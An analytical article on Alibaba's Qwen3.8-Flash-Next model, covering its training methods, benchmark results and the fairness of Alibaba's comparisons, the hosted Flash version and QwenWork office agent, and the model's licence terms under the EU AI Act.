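Training software often stores several matrices side by side as one. Orthogonalizing the combined matrix would mix unrelated parts, so the team separates the matrices first. Separating the matrices in the attention and GDN layers by head improved both loss and test scores.

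The stress tests showed that Muon makes training far more stable, but the team published no comparison with AdamW at normal settings that measures how many tokens Muon saves.

#### A higher learning rate and larger batches

More stable training allows larger steps. For earlier models, the team had worked out formulas that predict the best learning rate and batch size from smaller runs. Refitted for the new architecture and optimizer, the formulas predicted much higher values for both.

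The team tested the new learning rate on a model with 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active. They trained it five times on 419 billion tokens. The averages below cover seven tests.

| Settings | Batch (million tokens) | Learning rate | Average | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New formula | 8.4 | 0.00176 | 60.55 | 49.98 |
| Learning rate 29% lower | 8.4 | 0.00124 | 59.14 | 48.92 |
| Learning rate 41% higher | 8.4 | 0.00249 | 60.10 | 49.58 |
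| Batch 25% larger, with a matching learning rate | 10.5 | 0.00201 | 60.06 | 49.32 |
| Qwen3.5 recipe | 4.2 | 0.00068 | 56.41 | 45.54 |

The new settings beat the old recipe by 4.1 points with the same number of tokens and FLOPs. The old recipe also scored lowest on all seven tests. This is good evidence that the settings affect how much a model learns from a given amount of text. The exact values matter less, since all four new settings ended with losses within 0.0007 of each other, while the old recipe's loss was 0.0078 higher than the new formula's.

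But the experiment probably overstates the improvement over Qwen3.7-Plus. The team had tuned the old recipe for the old architecture with AdamW, but applied it here to a new design that needs different settings. Qwen3.7-Plus presumably had settings that suited it.

The run was also short, and an early lead can shrink as training goes on. The team's batch-size test, which trained a much smaller model (0.89 billion active parameters) on 4 trillion tokens, is somewhat reassuring. Doubling the batch from 12.6 to 25.2 million tokens, with a learning rate to match, lowered the final loss from 1.5774 to 1.5702. The gain was almost the same as in the larger model, after nearly ten times as many tokens. A batch of 37.7 million tokens did no better, with a loss of 1.5707. The team published no test scores for these runs.

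#### Starting with full-size batches

Large training runs often start with small batches and gradually increase their size, a practice called batch-size warmup. Early in training, even a small batch gives a good estimate of which way to adjust the weights, so a large one seems to waste compute.

The team tested batch-size warmup on the smaller model, starting at 6.3 million tokens per batch and reaching 25.2 million after 524 billion tokens. One run kept the peak learning rate of the run without warmup, and the other used a lower one. Both finished with a higher loss than the run without warmup, by 0.00025 and 0.00035, which is within the normal variation between runs. Small batches give noisier gradients, so the loss was higher during the warmup. The warmup runs could pull ahead briefly afterwards because they had taken more steps, but that lead disappeared as the learning rate fell.

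Warmup also required 18.8% more steps for the same number of tokens. Dropping it shortens training time, because steps must run one after another, while the work within a step can be split across many GPUs. But it doesn't reduce FLOPs, which depend on the number of tokens, so it doesn't account for any of the reduction to one-ninth of the compute.

### How does a ninefold gain compare with the usual pace?

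Several researchers have estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The last column of the table shows how long a ninefold reduction would take at each estimated rate.

| Estimate | Reduction per year | Time for a ninefold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study, models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 6 times | 15 months |
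| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | 9 times | 12 months |
| MIRI, models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 6 to 10 months |

The 2024 study covered 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as a halving of pre-training compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

For the 2025 estimates, Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and fitted a simple formula:

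capability = k × ln(training FLOPs) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from three families of Llama models. Using one family at a time gives a yearly factor of 4, 5 or 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

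The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The estimate includes improvements in post-training, so it is broader than the Qwen team's claim. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the result comes mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a huge advance by comparison.

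Judging by the version numbers, Qwen3.7-Plus came out between April and August 2026, less than five months before Flash-Next. If Alibaba built it on the base model of Qwen3.5, which is the same size, a fairer interval is about six months. A ninefold gain over either interval is much faster than most of these rates imply, and only the top of MIRI's range comes close.

That isn't a strong reason to doubt the claim. The estimates are averages over many developers, while Alibaba adopted several ideas at once that had been around for years, including n-gram tables (2021) and Muon (2024). A gain in one release may therefore reflect a longer period of progress.

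The ninefold gain also depends on the choice of predecessor. Additional training tokens bring smaller and smaller improvements, so if Alibaba trained Qwen3.7-Plus well into the range where more tokens helped little, a newer model could use far fewer tokens and lose little performance. Part of the gain would then come from the predecessor's long training rather than from better methods.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that such estimates depend strongly on the reference model, and also on scale. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, because some of the most important improvements save more compute as models get larger. The Qwen team's figure comes from a single pair of models, so it gives little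 basis for expecting the same saving in a much larger or smaller Qwen4 model.

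## How good is the model on coding and agent tasks?

Flash-Next is a very capable agent for a model with 6 billion active parameters. It scored 40 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 and 13 points behind the leaders. In the Qwen team's tests, it beat Qwen3.7-Plus on every coding and agent task, often by a wide margin. But Alibaba's advertised 9.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in software repair comes from an uneven comparison.

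### What the tests ask of a model

Most of these tests measure how well a model works as an agent. The model cannot act by itself, so it works through a harness, the software that carries out its commands. A typical coding test goes as follows:

1. The harness gives the model a task, such as a bug report, and a list of available actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. The model reasons about the task and chooses an action.
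3. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, for example an error message.
4. The two repeat this until the model stops or reaches a limit.
5. A checking program examines the result, often by running tests that the model has not seen.

The harness affects the score because it determines which tools the model has and how much of each result it gets to read.

Scores also depend on whether unfinished work earns credit. On OSWorld 2.0, in which the model operates a desktop computer, Flash-Next fully completed 19.4% of tasks (the binary score). Its partial score, which also gives credit for unfinished work, was 52.3 out of 100.

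### Alibaba's results

The table covers ten of the 22 tests on Unsloth's copy of the model card. The DeepSeek model is the version of V4-Flash released on 31 July. A dash means the card gives no score.

| Test | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering tasks) | 58.7 | 42.2 | 16.5 | 54.4 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixes to existing software) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
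| NL2Repo-Bench (a whole code project from a description) | 48.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 73.9 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 55.7 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 36.6 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tasks that need several tools) | 73.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 | 70.3 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam (very hard agent tasks) | 24.3 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 25.2 | – |
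| AndroidWorld (operating a phone) | 84.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | – | 62.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a desktop computer, binary score) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 35.9 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 40.0 |

Flash-Next beats both of the other Qwen models on all twelve of the card's text tests. It leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash on nine of the eleven tests that have scores for both, and Opus 4.6 on eight of nine.

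Flash-Next's clearest loss is on NL2Repo-Bench, where DeepSeek's model is 6.1 points ahead. Models must build a complete project, which may already exist online, so the team blocked commands such as "git clone" that would have let a model download the answer. DeepSeek's model also leads narrowly on Agents' Last Exam. (SemiAnalysis lists Flash-Next at 25.2 on that test, but the model card gives 25.2 as DeepSeek's score.) Opus 4.6 leads by 4.1 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests knowledge and reasoning more than taking actions.

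The model's lead over Qwen3.8-27B depends heavily on the kind of work. It is 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, which could easily be chance, but 16.5 points on DeepSWE and 22.3 on JobBench. The smaller dense model may therefore be about as good at repairing existing software.

#### Where the improvement came from

Flash-Next scored 42.2 points higher than Qwen3.7-Plus on DeepSWE, 28.1 higher on JobBench and 22.9 higher on Toolathlon Verified. It scored only 1.4 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 1.2 higher on Humanity's Last Exam.

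The base versions of the two models were about equal on short text tasks, so most of the agent gains probably come from post-training. Results from Qwen3.8-27B support this, because it has the older architecture but also scores far above Qwen3.7-Plus on DeepSWE and JobBench, and matches Flash-Next's binary score on OSWorld 2.0.

Two visual tests support the same conclusion. The team ran each one with and without a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run short programs while it works on a question.

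| Test | Flash-Next, no tool | Flash-Next, with tool | Qwen3.7-Plus, no tool | Qwen3.7-Plus, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision (mathematics problems with pictures) | 90.6 | 95.7 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| CharXiv (questions about scientific charts) | 84.6 | 90.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

Without the tool, the two models score about the same, though the older one is slightly better at reading charts. The tool adds five or six points to Flash-Next's scores and almost nothing to its predecessor's. Flash-Next seems to have improved mainly at using tools rather than at understanding images.

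### How fair are the comparisons?

#### The 9.1-point lead on SWE-bench Pro

Launch coverage, including the report by 凤凰网科技, repeated Alibaba's claim that the model beat Opus 4.6 by 9.1 points on SWE-bench Pro. That gap is the difference between scores from two versions of the test. The Qwen team corrected tasks that it considered faulty and retested its own models and DeepSeek's on the corrected set, but it used the officially published score for Opus 4.6.

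Corrections of this kind usually raise scores. A common fault in coding tests is a hidden check for something the task never mentions, such as a particular function name, which makes even good solutions fail. If 10% of the original tasks were impossible for this reason, Opus 4.6 would have solved 59.3% of the sound tasks (53.4 ÷ 0.9). If it did equally well on the repaired ones, Flash-Next's lead would shrink to 3.2 points, and the lead would disappear if about 15% of the original tasks were impossible.

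The team has not said how many tasks it corrected or how Flash-Next scored on the original set, so the true lead is unknown. The card mentions no such mismatch for two other coding tests. Flash-Next leads Opus 4.6 by 3.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and by 0.5 points on NL2Repo-Bench. These margins are probably a better guide to how the two models compare at coding.

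The mismatch does not affect the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team ran both models on the corrected tasks in the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Flash-Next scored 6.5 points higher.

#### The better of two harnesses on DeepSWE

For DeepSWE, the team ran the tests in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a simpler open-source harness, and reported the higher score. Flash-Next's 58.7 came from mini-SWE-agent. The card does not list its Claude Code score, so people who use the model in Claude Code should expect a lower one. The ranking is reasonably fair if the team tested every model in both harnesses, as the footnote suggests.

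#### Alibaba's own tests

The results on CoWorkBench, which Alibaba developed itself, are unusual. Flash-Next leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 28.8 points on CoWorkBench, but by an average of only 2.8 points on the other ten tests they share. Even Qwen3.7-Plus beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 20 points on CoWorkBench, although it loses to it on nine of the other ten tests.

The test may measure something Qwen models do especially well. Alibaba also chose both the test and its training tasks, so the two may be similar. Either way, the test is weak evidence that Flash-Next is better than DeepSeek's model at office work. Flash-Next's 14.4-point lead on JobBench is better evidence.

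Alibaba also created RecreationBench, in which a model rebuilds existing applications for computers, phones and the web. Flash-Next scored 49.9, Qwen3.8-27B 47.1 and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.2. The model card lists no scores for competitors' models.

#### Large leads over Opus 4.6 on images

Alibaba also advertised that Flash-Next leads Opus 4.6 by 22.5 points on AndroidWorld, 25.1 on MathVision and 31.5 on ERQA, which tests the kind of visual reasoning a robot needs. These figures match the model card, but the leads are mostly due to Opus 4.6's weakness on these tests. Flash-Next's predecessor, Qwen3.7-Plus, was already far ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three, and Flash-Next improved on Qwen3.7-Plus by only 3.5, 0.3 and 2.5 points.

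ClawEval-MM combines images with tool use. Flash-Next passed 64.4% of the tasks at least once in three tries, compared with 57.4% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Their average scores over the three tries were nearly equal, at 60.4 and 60.1, so someone who runs each task only once would notice little difference.

The Qwen team published a similar result the following month in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), its report on a related model that also processes sound. That model averaged 61.9 on ClawEval-MM, higher than Flash, but passed a smaller share of tasks in three tries (60.4%). Its AndroidWorld score was also higher, at 87.1.

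### Independent scores from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. It regularly replaces tests that have become too easy, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420*, but the same model scored 34 on version 4.3 and 20 on version 5.0.1.

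Flash-Next's score of 40 is on version 4.3. The table shows other models' scores on the same version, with reasoning settings in brackets. A higher setting lets the model think for longer.

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) and GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 42 |
| Flash-Next | 40 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B | 40 |
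| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (max) | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, best variant | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (xhigh) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | 32 |

These results confirm two of Alibaba's main comparisons. Flash-Next scores five points higher than the best variant of DeepSeek's V4-Flash (35 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*) and six points higher than Qwen3.8-27B. It also matches the much larger Qwen3.8 while using about one-sixteenth as many active parameters.

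#### Strengths and weaknesses

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gives the individual scores. Sonnet 5 is a mid-range Anthropic model from June 2026.

| Test | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office and analysis work, rating) | 1,587 | 1,178 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, rating) | 1,647 | 1,308 |
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business software) | 56% | 32% |
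| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 25% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long professional documents) | 16% | 9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 38% | 36% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51% | 54% |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 11% | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability, from −100 to 100) | −10 | −4 |

Flash-Next leads by a wide margin on the four agent tests. Sonnet 5 is slightly better at scientific programming, physics and factual reliability. Flash-Next leads by three points on the tenth test in the index, which uses long texts.

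AutomationBench-AA is particularly useful evidence because its test set is private, so Alibaba could not have trained the model on the questions. Artificial Analysis added both this test and the new Terminal-Bench in version 4.3. Of the percentage-scored tests, these two have the largest gaps between Flash-Next and Sonnet 5, so the new version probably widened Flash-Next's overall lead.

The GDPval-AA rating comes from comparing two models' work on the same task. Ratings of this type, called Elo ratings, translate a difference d into an expected share of wins:

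share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Flash-Next is rated 339 points above Sonnet 5 here, so by the standard formula it would win about 88% of direct comparisons between the two. Qwen3.8-Max was rated 1,739 in August, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. If the ratings have not shifted since, Flash-Next would win about 37% of comparisons with Qwen3.8-Max.

On GDP.pdf, a task counts only if the answer meets every criterion that experts set for it, so scores are low for all models. In September results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Flash-Next scored 16%, compared with 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. A user who needs a complete and correct answer from a long contract or financial report would do better with one of the other two models.

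Flash-Next's negative score on AA-Omniscience means it gave more wrong answers than right ones. The test does not penalise declining to answer, so the model could have avoided a negative score by declining to answer more of the questions it got wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam is the only test that appears on both this list and Alibaba's card. Artificial Analysis measured 38%, slightly above Alibaba's 35.9%. The two set-ups may differ, but there is no sign here that Alibaba exaggerated its score.

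Flash-Next took about 24 minutes per task, compared with seven for Sonnet 5, and generated more than twice as many tokens, although it still cost much less.

### Did it come close to Claude Opus 4.8?

Alibaba said the model was close to Opus 4.8, but the model card doesn't directly support this claim because it includes no scores for Opus 4.8. Independent results provide only indirect evidence, though they make the claim plausible.

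In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a score of 56 on version 4.1 of the index. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reported that Qwen3.8-Max also scored 56 in August. Flash-Next then matched the open-weight version of Qwen3.8-Max on version 4.3. If both comparisons hold, Flash-Next is roughly level with Opus 4.8. But version 4.3 has different tests, including harder agent tasks, and they may have lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score more than Opus 4.8's.

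LLMBase, a site that lists models and their prices, gives Flash-Next an intelligence score of 55.8. That would also put it level with Opus 4.8 on version 4.1 of the index, but the site does not identify the index or version it used, so the score is weak evidence.

Alibaba's choice of rivals made Flash-Next look closer to the frontier than it was. Alibaba compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was at least two Opus models behind. Claude Opus 5 was already available by the end of July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the time. That was about four or five points above Opus 4.8.

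### Puzzles under a time limit

Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67 with Flash-Next on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to solving 68 of the benchmark's 120 semi-private tasks. The model had two attempts at transforming each new grid, and every cell had to be right. Their system had to run offline on four small GPUs and attempt both these tasks and another 120 hidden ones within twelve hours. Under the same limits, their best result with Qwen3.8-27B was 44.03. The best reported score from 2025 was 24.03, though that was on the other set of hidden tasks.

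The score measures the whole system, including the reduced set of experts and the program-checking tool. For Qwen3.8-27B, most of the improvement from 26.81 to 44.03 came from changes to how the researchers ran the model, including a step in which it wrote a program for the rule and tested it on the examples. The study therefore cannot show how much of the 12.6-point gap between the two models comes from Flash-Next's reasoning.

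Speed was probably part of the reason. Qwen3.8-27B could write about 62,000 tokens per test grid in twelve hours, enough for only one long attempt. In tests on public tasks, it reached its token limit and had to answer at once in 168 attempts, and only 14 of those answers were right. Flash-Next uses less than a quarter as many parameters per token, which helps under a deadline. But it took up so much memory that, before the researchers removed some of its experts, the four GPUs could cache only 550,000 tokens across all the puzzles in progress. Removing experts and storing part of the cache at lower precision raised this to 1.96 million.

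The result comes from a single run. A smaller model's scores in the study had a standard deviation of about two points across repeated runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Reasoning effort also affects scores on these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Qwen3.8-27B without the twelve-hour limit and measured 42.4% at the highest effort setting and 22.8% at the lowest. Flash-Next has similar settings, but Alibaba does not state on its card which one produced the scores. Someone who uses a low setting to save time may get much weaker results.

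### Where the model stood in December 2026

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a test-taker answers correctly. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranked Flash-Next seventh among large open-weight models on version 1 of the index.

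| Model | Progress Index v1 | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 341 | 104 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 327 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | 324 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 323 | 40 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | 322 | 25 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 321 | 42 |
| Flash-Next | 320 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B | 318 | 95 |

The third- to eighth-place models are within six points of one another, so their exact order means little. Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly ahead. Flash-Next stands out for its efficiency, since every other model with a similar score uses at least 16 billion parameters per token.

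By December, Artificial Analysis' *대형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(>150B)*, a later edition of the same ranking, had added Amazon Ergo at 323 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview at 321. ERNIE has 14 billion active parameters, so it comes closer to Flash-Next's efficiency than the earlier rivals did. Scores for models in both editions fell by one to six points. A typical drop would put Flash-Next at about 317, still close to the middle of the group.

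The newest versions of the Intelligence Index, which have harder tests, show a larger gap at the top. On version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33, and both MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Ling 3.1 Flash 30. Flash-Next would probably score about 30, because it was next to the last two on the Progress Index.

Alibaba had also released newer, stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the September update of Max at 34 on version 5.0.2, against a median of 44 for comparable models, and recommends Qwen4 Max instead. In December, Flash-Next was therefore well behind the best models on the hardest agent tasks, but competitive with open-weight models that use several times as many parameters per token.

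## Qwen3.8-Flash or Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: what is the difference?

People can download Flash-Next and run it themselves, while Alibaba runs Flash on its own servers and sells access by the token. Flash handles a million tokens by default and has built-in tools, but customers can't download or fine-tune it. Flash-Next gives users more freedom, though its licence requires some companies to get Alibaba's agreement before using it commercially. The benchmark scores given for Flash in launch publicity are the ones on Flash-Next's model card.

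| | Flash-Next | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| How to get it | Download from Hugging Face or ModelScope | Alibaba's API, or the office agent QwenWork |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens, or up to 1 million with YaRN | 1 million tokens by default |
| Tools | The user's own software supplies them | Some built in, depending on the region |
| Fine-tuning | Allowed | Not available |
| Cost | No fee for the parameters, but the user needs hardware | A charge per token |
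| Alibaba's benchmark scores | 22 tests on the model card | None on the model card or the product page |

The model card, copied by the Hugging Face user SautronH20, describes Flash as the "official version" based on Flash-Next, with "more production features". It doesn't state whether the two have identical parameters. Software around the model could provide both features the card names, the longer context and the tools, so Flash may be Flash-Next with added software, but Alibaba may also have trained it further.

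### What the hosted version adds

Alibaba Cloud's product page lists Flash as available in Beijing, Singapore, Frankfurt, Tokyo, Virginia and Hong Kong. In all of these locations, the model can call functions in the customer's own software and return answers in a fixed format. Built-in web search works only in Beijing and Singapore, so a company using the Frankfurt service has to connect its own tool to search the web. The API accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so developers can use Flash in coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code.

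The million-token window has to hold the prompt, the model's reasoning and the answer. Flash accepts prompts of up to 983,616 tokens in thinking mode, but a prompt that long leaves only 16,384 tokens for the reasoning and answer. Allowing the maximum of 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the answer limits the prompt to about 607,000 tokens.

The product page describes Flash's million-token window as native, whereas the model card gives Flash-Next's native limit as 262,144 tokens. If Flash has the same parameters, it probably reaches a million tokens through YaRN or a similar extension. In that case, it probably also has trouble telling similar passages apart beyond 262,144 tokens, as Flash-Next did. Alibaba may have fixed this with more training, but neither document gives long-text scores for Flash.

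### How the two names became mixed up

Alibaba's own announcement caused much of the confusion. Following it, 凤凰网科技 reported on launch night that Alibaba had released Qwen3.8-Flash and open-sourced it at the same time, but the files Alibaba published are Flash-Next's. The article also credited Flash with leads over Claude Opus 4.6 that come from Flash-Next's model card.

Some coverage also mixed up the specifications. 第一财经, citing the Qwen team, said Flash has a native window of 262,144 tokens that YaRN can extend, which describes the downloadable version. The local news report *AI“打工搭子”又升级了！千问办公推出全新模式，Token消耗平均减少75%* (陈, 2026) separates the two more clearly, covering Flash as the new model in QwenWork and then mentioning that Alibaba also released Flash-Next's weights.

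Flash-Next's scores are still the best available guide to Flash, but web search could help Flash do better on factual questions. Flash could also do worse on short texts if Alibaba keeps YaRN on all the time to support the million-token default, instead of turning it on only for long prompts.

### What is QwenWork?

QwenWork (千问办公) is an AI agent for office work. Alibaba merged its earlier products QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong into it and opened a public beta on 3 August, according to 爱范儿's *实测千问办公：阿里这个 AI 专家，真的能帮你带货* (2026). The user chooses a folder on their computer and describes a goal. QwenWork breaks the goal into steps, reads the files, runs commands, uses a browser if necessary, and saves the finished report, slides or web page in the folder. It can also run tasks on a schedule and connect to messaging apps such as DingTalk, Feishu and WeChat.

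爱范儿 tested QwenWork with Qwen3.8-Max before Flash was available. The reviewer asked what was filling up a Mac's disk, and QwenWork produced a report that sorted the contents into caches that were safe to delete, app data that needed checking, and personal files.

QwenWork's safety prompts were uneven. Before running a command that would permanently delete a file, it named the file, explained the command and asked for permission. It also warned that forcing a program to close might lose unsaved data, but it identified the program only by a process number, so the reviewer couldn't tell which program would close.

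*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that in August the beta was free in China but required a subscription in the United States. Flash reached QwenWork on the evening of 26 August, probably before the API opened. 凤凰网科技 reported that all users could choose it through the new Standard mode from the next day.

QwenWork uses its own variant of Flash, which the Qwen and QwenWork teams trained further to plan multi-step tasks, choose tools and compress long contexts. They also adapted the harness to this variant. Results in QwenWork may therefore differ from those a developer gets through the API or by running Flash-Next.

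### Is Standard mode good enough for most office work?

In early August, QwenWork offered Advanced, Basic and Economy tiers alongside Qwen3.8-Max, according to DoNews's *Qwen3.8，是千问办公的“塞尔达”吗？* (2026). Alibaba then reduced the tiers to a Standard tier, which uses Flash, and an Advanced tier for more complex tasks. Alibaba claims that Standard can handle 95% of everyday tasks, roughly doubles generation speed and uses 75% fewer tokens on average.

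These figures are hard to interpret because the launch reports don't identify the older mode or model used for comparison. "Generation speed" is also ambiguous. If it means tokens per second, a task that needs a quarter of the tokens would take an eighth of the generation time. If it means how quickly QwenWork finishes a task, the time would only halve. The specially trained variant and the new harness also contributed to the savings, so the figures don't measure Flash's efficiency by itself.

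For 钛媒体's *千问说95%的办公任务标准模式就够了，实测结果有点微妙*, published on 14 September, the reporter Huang Xiaobin asked both modes to turn nine broker reports on Alibaba into a Word document and then into a single slide. Two of the files were the same report under different names, and both modes detected the duplicate.

Standard mode wrote the document in 10 minutes 24 seconds. The document grouped the material by subject and reported brokers' profit forecasts of 91.8 to 128.4 billion yuan, with a warning that the forecasts used different definitions, but it included little explanation of why they differed. Advanced mode added a list of the reports and attributed the gap mainly to different assumptions about AI research spending and cloud computing profit margins.

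Standard mode made the slide in 3 minutes 17 seconds, but some of the text was too small to read in a meeting room. Advanced mode took 10 minutes 18 seconds, partly because it checked its first version and fixed overlapping boxes and pale text.

This was one task, and harder than much everyday office work, so it can't confirm or refute the 95% claim. It suggests that Standard mode is good enough for a first draft that someone will edit, and that Advanced mode is worth the wait when the reasoning behind the numbers matters. When Huang tested QwenWork, it preselected Standard mode and marked it as recommended, but users could choose Advanced or pick Qwen3.8-Max by name.

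QwenWork limits use through credits. Alibaba says Standard mode uses fewer of them per task, but 凤凰网科技's report gives no figure per task and no maximum. Credits could run out quickly before Standard mode existed. In early tests that DoNews describes, one set of three tasks used about 1,000 credits, although one of the three failed. Another tester spent 2,000 credits on a single web page with a 3D rocket simulation, after two hours and three errors.

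### What does the Flash-Next licence allow?

Most people and companies can use Flash-Next commercially for free. Under the Qwen Community License 1.0, Qwen gives permission to use, copy, modify, host, fine-tune and sell the model, subject to these conditions:

- Every copy, or substantial part of one, must include the copyright notice and the permission text.
- A commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name in its interface.
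- A company needs a separate licence before any commercial use if it, or one of its affiliates, runs a "Model as a Service" or "AI Work Assistant" business.

"Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to a language model and control over its inputs, settings or training data, for example through an API. A company that only passes requests on to models hosted by others doesn't count. An "AI Work Assistant" is an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. The licence gives two Alibaba products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples, so this condition restricts companies that compete with them.

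The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

| User | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| A law firm that runs the model for its own staff | The notice |
| A small online shop with an AI shopping assistant | The notice |
| A game with 150 million monthly users | The notice, and the model's name on display |
| A start-up that sells API access to the model | A separate licence, however small its revenue |
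| A company that sells a coding assistant and wants to use Flash-Next in an unrelated game | A separate licence |

The condition depends on what the company and its affiliates do, so it can cover products that have nothing to do with model access or office work. Internal use is exempt, but only if no outsider gets access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. A cloud company that used Flash-Next to write its public advertising would probably not be exempt.

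The licence exempts an assistant that is just one feature of a product with a different main purpose, such as a photo editor. Whether a word processor with an AI assistant qualifies is less clear, because its main purpose is office work even without AI. A company in that position would do well to ask Alibaba before building on the model.

Flash-Next's licence is stricter than the one for the much larger Qwen3.8-Max. It requires companies that sell model access or coding assistants to get a separate licence, whatever their revenue. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Max's licence requires this only of companies with revenue above $50 million a year, and that its thresholds for displaying the name are the same as Flash-Next's.

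The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* reported that Alibaba planned to copy Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, which asks its partners for a share of revenue above a threshold. Flash-Next's licence sets no fee or revenue share and leaves the terms to negotiation. Its separate-licence rule has no threshold, so it affects small providers as well as the biggest users.

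#### How it differs from Apache 2.0

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B twelve days earlier under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* explains that developers may use, modify and redistribute that model commercially. They have to keep the licence and notices and mark the files they change, but they may sell API access or build a rival to QwenWork without asking permission. They don't have to display the model's name, however many users their product has.

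Apache 2.0 also expressly grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents. The Qwen licence doesn't mention patents, so a company is less certain whether Alibaba could make a patent claim against it.

### Does the licence matter under the EU AI Act?

Constantin (2026) argued on launch day, in *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, that the licence might not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. She is probably right, but the exemption removes only some of a developer's duties and would not help Alibaba with the hosted version.

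The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, 2025). Articles 53 and 54 set out the main duties of companies that provide them.

| Duty | Does an open-source licence remove it? |
|---|---|
| Prepare technical documentation for regulators | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes |
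| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is outside it | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

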